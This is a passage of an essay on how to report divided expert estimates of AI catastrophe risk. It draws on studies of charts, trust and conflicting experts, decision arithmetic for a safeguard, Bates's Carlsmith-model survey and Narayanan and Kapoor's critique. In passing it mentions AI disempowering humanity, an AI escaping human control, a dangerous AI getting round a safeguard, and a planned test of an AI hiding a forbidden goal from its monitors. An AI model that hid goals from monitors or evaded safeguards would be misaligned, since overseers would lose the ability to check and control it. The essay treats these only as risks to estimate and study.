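*Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020) compared four kinds of chart, each with and without a line at the mean. As the researchers expected, the line biased people slightly toward paying less attention to uncertainty. It would probably do more harm when expert opinion is polarized.

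Readers do better with quantile dot plots, which show a probability distribution as, say, 20 dots, each representing a 5% chance. To find the chance that a bus arrives within ten minutes, a reader can count the dots before the ten-minute mark. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* cites a study in which people estimated probabilities more accurately from quantile dot plots than from density curves. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) describes a 2018 experiment in which participants used one of twelve displays of bus arrival times to decide when to leave, with payoffs that depended on their choice. *From Delays to Densities* (2024) cites that experiment as evidence that quantile dot plots work.

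*From Delays to Densities* also found that readers need these charts explained. In its first pilot study, participants didn't know the format and thought it looked vaguer than a density curve. Participants in a second pilot, who were given an explanation, ranked it as more concrete than the curve.

Readers could also mistake 20 dots showing one person's forecast for the answers of 20 people, so the caption has to explain which they are. A chart could instead use each dot to represent 5% of a large panel. For the general wording in 2023, about five of the 20 dots would be at 1% or below and about five at 20% or above. That would show the spread of opinion much better than a median, though the experiments above tested charts of a single distribution, not a divided panel.

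### Experts who conflict and experts who agree on a range

Two experts might both put a risk between 10% and 30%, or one might say 10% and the other 30%. The range is the same in both cases, but people often react to them differently.

In three studies reported in *Conflict aversion*, Smithson (1999) found that people generally preferred vague messages that agreed with each other over messages that conflicted, even when both contained the same information and came from equally believable sources. They also considered conflicting sources less credible. But when the outcome was bad, preferences were almost evenly split, so people may mind conflict less when the subject is a catastrophe. In *Conflict and Ambiguity*, Smithson later found in a sample of 395 adults that people see conflict even when two experts' ranges have the same midpoint and one lies inside the other, such as 5–15% and 8–12%.

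Professionals react to conflict too. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is imprecise knowledge better than conflicting expertise?*, asked American insurers to set premiums for floods, hurricanes and house fires. Sometimes the probability of a loss was precise, sometimes groups of experts agreed on a range, and sometimes each group gave a different precise figure. Insurers charged more when the probability was uncertain. For floods and hurricanes they tended to charge more when the experts conflicted than when they agreed on a range, but for fires they charged less. This may be because people faced with two conflicting figures feel they must choose one, and the higher one seems safer for a catastrophe.

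*Aggregating imprecise or conflicting beliefs* (Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker, 2012) reports two experiments in which people treated conflicting beliefs differently from a shared range with the same information, and more so when some of the sources expressed certainty. Panels on AI risk often include people who are certain, as the answers of exactly 0% show.

*Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* found that when people chose between a small certain payment and a larger uncertain one, it made no difference whether the uncertainty came from conflicting sources or from a vague range. When they compared the two kinds of uncertainty directly, they overwhelmingly avoided conflict. Readers who see only a report that one source gives 25% and another 75% apparently treat it as a range of 25–75%.

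Most readers of a survey see one result at a time, so they are closer to the first situation. If they are told that one camp puts the risk at 0.1% and another at 20%, they may remember "0.1% to 20%" and imagine that most experts are in the middle. A chart that shows the gap between the camps might prevent this, but these experiments did not test one.

### Whether admitting disagreement costs trust

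Survey organisers might have a reason to publish only the median if conflicting experts seem less credible. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* includes evidence from messages in which half the experts saw a link between aluminium and Alzheimer's disease and half denied it. Readers tended to trust the source of these messages less than when all the experts agreed that the link was uncertain.

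The largest review of such experiments is *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020). It covers 48 publications with 68 experiments and 38,947 participants, and separates disagreement among experts from numerical ranges and probabilities. In 17 of the publications, disagreement had a negative effect. Gustafson and Rice conclude that it never had a positive one, although their table includes an experiment on electromagnetic fields in which it improved readers' opinion of the state of knowledge. They report that ranges and probabilities had only positive effects or none.

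The 17 negative findings are less worrying than they look. In seven of them, the only negative effect was that readers thought the scientists were less certain, or felt less certain themselves. Readers who respond this way to learning that experts disagree have understood the message. Only four found that readers trusted the message or its source less. Gustafson and Rice left out experiments with charts, so their review covers only words and numbers.

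*The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics* (Gustafson and Rice, 2019) tested four kinds of uncertainty on 2,247 Americans. Most had no significant effect. Disagreement had some small negative effects for climate change, but none for the labelling of genetically modified food or for the dangers of machinery.

People's existing opinions can affect how they respond to reported disagreement more than the disagreement itself does. The 2020 review describes an experiment in which reports that scientists disagreed about vaccine safety made vaccine supporters more supportive and opponents less supportive. In another experiment, telling people that more experts agreed on an environmental policy raised support among those who trusted scientists and lowered it among those who didn't.

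Other well-known studies concern numerical ranges rather than expert disagreement. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people in total and one with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. Some also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others instead read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

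| Average rating | Figure only | With a range | With words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the number | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the source | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

Readers noticed the range, but it did not significantly reduce their trust in the number or its source. The vague wording reduced both. When van der Bles and colleagues combined the online experiments, ranges did lower trust in the number, by 0.15 standard deviations. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* similarly found that ranges slightly lowered trust in COVID-19 figures but not in their source, while vague wording lowered both. That study had more than 10,000 participants in 12 countries, according to Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics*.

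Later work weakens the contrast that Gustafson and Rice drew between disagreement and ranges. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles and found that disagreement lowered readers' attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations and numerical uncertainty by 0.15. Neither affected credibility. Both effects are tiny. A difference of 0.12 means that a random reader who had been told of the disagreement would have a less favourable attitude than a random reader who had not about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect.

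Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, examined only how communicating uncertainty in general affects trust in the source. They combined 28 studies, 23 of which had found no effect, and found no overall effect. They note that most of the studies used fictitious communicators, and that some of the messages meant as a neutral comparison presented the findings as certain.

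This evidence does not support hiding a panel's disagreement to protect the organisers' reputation. The loss of trust seems to be small or zero, and vague statements that a figure is uncertain may reduce trust more than the numbers would. But a message about a food label or an unemployment figure is very different from a report that half of a panel expects almost no danger and the other half expects a one in five chance of catastrophe.

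## When a decision needs one number and when it needs the spread

A government deciding whether to pay for a precaution can't leave a disagreement unresolved the way readers of a chart can. In the earlier panel of ten, five members put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and five put it at 20%. Suppose the government can buy a safeguard for $5 billion that removes a possible loss of $100 billion.

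### One number for one choice

If each camp is equally likely to be right, the chance of the loss is the average of 0.1% and 20%, or 10.05%. Without the safeguard, the expected loss is 10.05% of 100, or 10.05, so the government should pay 5 for the safeguard. The choice would be the same if all ten members had said 10.05%, because expected loss is proportional to probability. For a single choice between fixed options, only the average probability matters.

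The government needs the arithmetic mean because it doesn't know which of two accounts is right. The geometric mean of odds, 1.6%, would put the expected loss at only 1.6, and the government would reject the safeguard. The median is also unsuitable, because an eleventh member could decide the purchase alone. Survey organisers usually lead with the median, which is better suited to summarising opinion than to calculating costs.

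The mean depends on how much weight each camp gets, and the split of five against five may only reflect whom the organisers invited. The safeguard is worth its price if the probability is above 5%, which holds if the high camp has at least a 25% chance of being right. David Keith's method for climate experts is to work through the decision under each view separately. Here, the safeguard is worth buying under the high camp's view but not under the low camp's. The government then only has to judge whether the high camp's chance of being right is at least 25%.

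### When the spread changes the decision

The government may also be able to pay for research before it decides. Suppose the research would show for certain which camp is right. If the low camp is right, the government skips the safeguard and accepts an expected loss of 0.1. If the high camp is right, it pays 5 for the safeguard. Each result is equally likely, so the expected cost is half of 0.1 plus half of 5, or 2.55. The expected cost without research is 5, so the research is worth up to 2.45.

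If every panel member says 10.05%, finding out which member is right is worth nothing, because the government would buy the safeguard in any case. But each member might have reached 10.05% by averaging two equally likely possibilities, a risk of 0.1% and a risk of 20%. Research that showed which was true would again be worth 2.45. Disagreement therefore suggests that research may be valuable, but to find out, organisers should also ask each person what evidence would change their answer.

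Real research is less reliable. If a study identifies the right camp 80% of the time, a result in favour of the low camp still leaves a 20% chance that the high camp is right. The average risk is then 4.08%, just low enough to skip the safeguard, and the study is worth only 0.46. A study that is right less than about 75% of the time is worth nothing, because neither result would change the decision. If a third of the risk comes before the research ends, waiting exposes the government to an expected loss of 3.35, which is more than the research could save.

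The spread also matters if the safeguard's effectiveness depends on which camp is right. Suppose it prevents the whole loss if the low camp is right, but only a fifth of it if the high camp is right, because a dangerous AI would get round it. It then prevents an expected loss of only 2.05, which is less than its price, so the government should not buy it. Multiplying its average effectiveness of 60% by the average expected loss of 10.05 gives about 6, which would make it look worth the price. That figure is too high because nearly all the risk comes from the case where the high camp is right and the safeguard works badly.

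Finally, a decision needs the spread when the same risk comes up repeatedly. If ten AI systems each carry an independent 10.05% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 65%. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% for every system or 20% for every system, the mean is still 10.05%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1% or 89%, which averages 45%. Using only the mean in this calculation overestimates the danger.

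### Bates on the distribution

Alex Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022) that the distribution of risk around a central estimate matters at least as much as the estimate. He entered the essay in a contest held by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if very capable AI is invented.

Bates used a model by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith in which six things must all happen before AI permanently disempowers humanity. For example, people must have strong incentives to build powerful AI, and it must be harder to build AI with the right goals than AI that merely looks safe. He asked 42 readers of online forums, 14 of whom called themselves experts, how likely each thing was if the earlier ones had happened. The product of the average answers was 18.7%. When he asked for the overall probability directly, the average was 23.2%.

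He then generated 5,000 artificial forecasts. For each one, he randomly drew one respondent's answer to each of the six questions and multiplied the six answers. About half of the forecasts were below 3%, and about 5% were at 50% or more. Their mean was 9.65%, and their geometric mean of odds was 1.6%, which he made his headline figure.

The results lean towards low risk because one low answer pulls the product down and a high answer can't make up for it. Six steps at 60% give 4.7%, while four steps at 60%, one at 10% and one at 100% give only 1.3%. Bates concludes that funders should make separate plans for a low-risk and a high-risk world and spend more on finding out which we live in. The research calculation above supports that advice.

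His pooling method is harder to defend because it mixes different people's answers at random, while people who are optimistic about one step are probably optimistic about others for the same reasons. One commenter imagined two people, Aida, who gives each of six steps 10%, and Bjorn, who gives each step 99%. Aida's overall risk is one in a million and Bjorn's is 94%, so the average is 47%. If a program picks one of their answers at random for each step, the mean falls to 2.6%, because nearly every simulated forecast combines some of Aida's answers with some of Bjorn's.

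Bates admitted in the essay that correlated answers would break the method, and he checked how much they mattered. When he multiplied each respondent's own six answers, the mean was 17.3% instead of 9.6%. He thought mixing answers from different respondents might have cut his result by about half, which he considered neither negligible nor fatal. The method is also sensitive to extreme answers. When he removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

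Other commenters objected to the geometric mean itself. Bates's own results gave a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk exceeds 35%. Those worlds alone add at least 2.7 percentage points to the overall risk, which is more than the geometric mean of 1.6%. This objection is right for anyone who has to act on the figure. For our safeguard, 1.6% and 9.65% lead to opposite decisions, and 9.65% is the one to use. Bates kept a weak preference for the geometric mean but said no single statistic could replace the distribution.

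The distribution may not describe what he hoped, either. One person might answer 50% because they think the outcome is pure luck, and another because they think the problem is either very easy or very hard. The method treats both answers the same way. When half of the artificial forecasts are below 3%, that shows how the respondents' answers vary, but it doesn't mean the true risk has an even chance of being below 3%.

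His survey found a likely source of the disagreement. On five of the six steps, the experts' average was within seven percentage points of the average for all respondents. On whether a misaligned AI with access to powerful resources would go on to disempower humanity, the experts averaged 75.9% and all respondents 57.0%. That step, in effect whether people could contain such an AI, accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two groups' overall estimates.

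### Narayanan and Kapoor against using the figures

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that the spread is a reason to use none of the numbers. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. A quarter of the superforecasters gave answers too close to zero to distinguish from it on the chart.

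They see three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction through AI. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a huge asteroid strike by extrapolating from thousands of small ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. The third way is personal judgment, which might deserve trust if the forecaster had a good record.

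A forecaster's track record can't show whether they exaggerate tiny risks. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. A forecaster who says 1% when the truth is one in a million can therefore have an excellent record.

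They also argue that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their view, developers who would have to stop releasing their models openly deserve an explanation better than a guess. They call surveying researchers and publishing an aggregate "misinformative". They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and instead choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible.

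One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident, as Narayanan and Kapoor are, that such restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase it. The reader also wanted policies to be helpful if the risk is high. This is a strong reply, because Narayanan and Kapoor's rule accepts only policies that are worthwhile even if the risk is negligible. It would exclude our safeguard, which costs 5 and saves 0.1 if the low camp is right. Under such a rule, the lowest estimate is enough to reject a policy, whatever the other estimates are.

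Their partial defence is that people who want to restrict others' freedom should carry the burden of proof. That is reasonable for a ban on open models, but less so for a safeguard that a government buys with its own money. In either case, refusing to state a probability does not avoid the decision. A government that rejects the safeguard because of its cost is acting as if the risk were below 5%.

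Another reader pointed out that a decision about a policy needs an estimate of what the policy would change. If astronomers found an asteroid on course for Earth, people would probably try to divert it, so the overall chance of an impact is low. That doesn't make diverting asteroids unnecessary. Most p(doom) figures don't specify how much protection the forecaster expects people to put in place. The reader doubted that anyone could define an AI industry without any protection, since companies need controllable products anyway. Our calculation assumed that 10.05% was the risk without the safeguard. If some panelists had assumed that the government would buy the safeguard, the calculation would undervalue it.

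In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities for rare and unprecedented events. Hickman argues that they make it possible to track who predicts AI progress accurately, and that they complement scenario planning. That works for AI progress, but the hundred million forecasts are a good reason to doubt that a record of accuracy there would help with extinction. The host of Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses the pair of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability can express a degree of belief without any past cases to count. The pair accept that people can give such probabilities, but object that these particular ones have too little basis to justify policy.

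### Disagreement in words

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) was written for governments with guidance from more than 100 experts, including Narayanan and Kapoor, and does not recommend policies. It reports that expert opinion "varies greatly" on how likely AI systems are to escape human control permanently. Some experts consider it implausible, and others think it likely enough to deserve attention given how severe it could be.

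They trace the disagreement to three questions: what AI systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities against people's intentions, and where people will deploy them. A policymaker worried mainly about deployment can limit which systems AI may control, while one worried about the systems' tendencies can fund research on those tendencies. But "varies greatly" could describe a panel split between 0.1% and 20% or one split between 10% and 90%, and the two splits would justify very different spending.

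Bengio and colleagues report separate forecasts of the speed of progress for AI forecasting experts and superforecasters. In a pilot study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the next few years would compress six years of progress into two, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. If AI is assumed to outperform human researchers on month-long projects, the estimate rises to 18%, which must be the superforecasters' figure because the experts were already at 20%. That assumption therefore accounts for most of the gap between the groups.

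They also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may adopt measures that don't work, and those that wait may leave people exposed. In our example, the choice is whether to buy the safeguard now or pay for research first, but nobody can work out which is cheaper without probabilities.

### Five ways to report a divided panel

Suppose the panel of ten has four superforecasters, three of them in the low camp, and six AI researchers, four of them in the high camp.

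| Proposal | Result for the panel of ten | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Spread beside the median | Median 10.05%, interquartile range 0.1% to 20% | That nobody is in the middle |
| One figure per group | Superforecasters 0.1%, AI researchers 20% | The three people who disagree with their own group |
| Share above a threshold | Five of ten give 5% or more | How far above or below 5% they are |
| Cruxes | The question that divides the camps | How likely each side thinks a catastrophe is |
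| No number | "Opinion varies greatly" | The size of the disagreement |

Reporting the spread alongside the median is the easiest improvement, and it may be enough for a panel whose answers form one cluster. There is a case for keeping the median for such a panel, because pooled medians did well on the questions from the 2022 tournament that have resolved. For a split panel, the organisers need to show the individual answers.

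Separate figures for each group help when the groups differ, but here they make a disagreement within each profession look like a disagreement between the two. They also encourage readers to ask which profession to trust, when it would be more useful to ask why four of the AI researchers disagree with the other two.

Shares are the best format for a survey of thousands, provided that the threshold comes from a decision. Our safeguard breaks even at 5%, so the government needs the share at or above 5%, not the share above 10%. But the government can't just follow the majority. If 70% of a panel say 0.1% and 30% say 20%, most members would reject the safeguard, yet the mean is 6.07%, so buying it is right. Readers may also mistake a share of forecasters for a probability, as happened with LEAP's 23%, so the sentence should mention the people, as in "five of the ten forecasters".

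Unlike the other proposals, cruxes show which research to fund. But they take much longer to collect, because interviewers have to ask each side how much a given answer would change its estimate. The two sides may also name different cruxes, or ones that nobody can settle in time for the decision.

Leaving out numbers avoids false precision, but people misread words even more than numbers, as Sherman Kent found with "serious possibility". People misread numbers too. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, about a thousand times what they would call optimistic.

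Every proposal that gives more than one figure faces the objection that readers will pick the one they like. A campaign group could quote the 20% and an AI company the 0.1%. This will happen, but reporting a single number doesn't prevent it, because people can still choose among surveys, wordings and pooling methods, as *The AI Dilemma* did with the wording. Organisers could announce in advance how they will calculate the mean, as Roger Cooke's supporters suggest, and still publish every answer. An official who used 0.1% in a cost calculation would then have to explain why.

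### A model report

An invented report on the panel could read as follows.

> Ten forecasters split evenly between 0.1% and 20% when asked, "What is the probability that, before 2100, AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, if governments adopt no new safeguards?" Four AI researchers and one superforecaster gave 20%, with a range of 5% to 40%. Two AI researchers and three superforecasters gave 0.1%, with a range of 0.01% to 1%. The organisers had invited 25 AI researchers and 15 superforecasters, so those who replied may not be typical of either profession. The two camps also disagree about a test planned for next year, in which developers will train an AI system to hide a forbidden goal from its monitors. The high camp gives the system a 50% chance of success, and would move to 32% if it succeeds and 8% if it fails. The low camp gives it a 2.5% chance, and would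 move to 2% if it succeeds and 0.05% if it fails. The mean estimate, for use in cost calculations, is 10.05%, which gives both camps equal weight but is not close to any forecaster's own estimate.

The government can use this to work out what the test is worth. If the system succeeds, the government should buy the safeguard. If it fails, the low camp is more likely to be right than before, because it expected failure more confidently. The high camp's chance of being right drops from a half to about a third, and the average risk falls to about 2.7%, so the government should not buy. If little of the risk falls before next year, waiting for the result reduces the expected cost from 5 to about 3.3. That saves about 1.7, compared with 2.45 for perfect research.

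The model report is about 200 words long, and most newspapers would print one or two sentences of it, so it opens with both camps' figures and gives the mean last.
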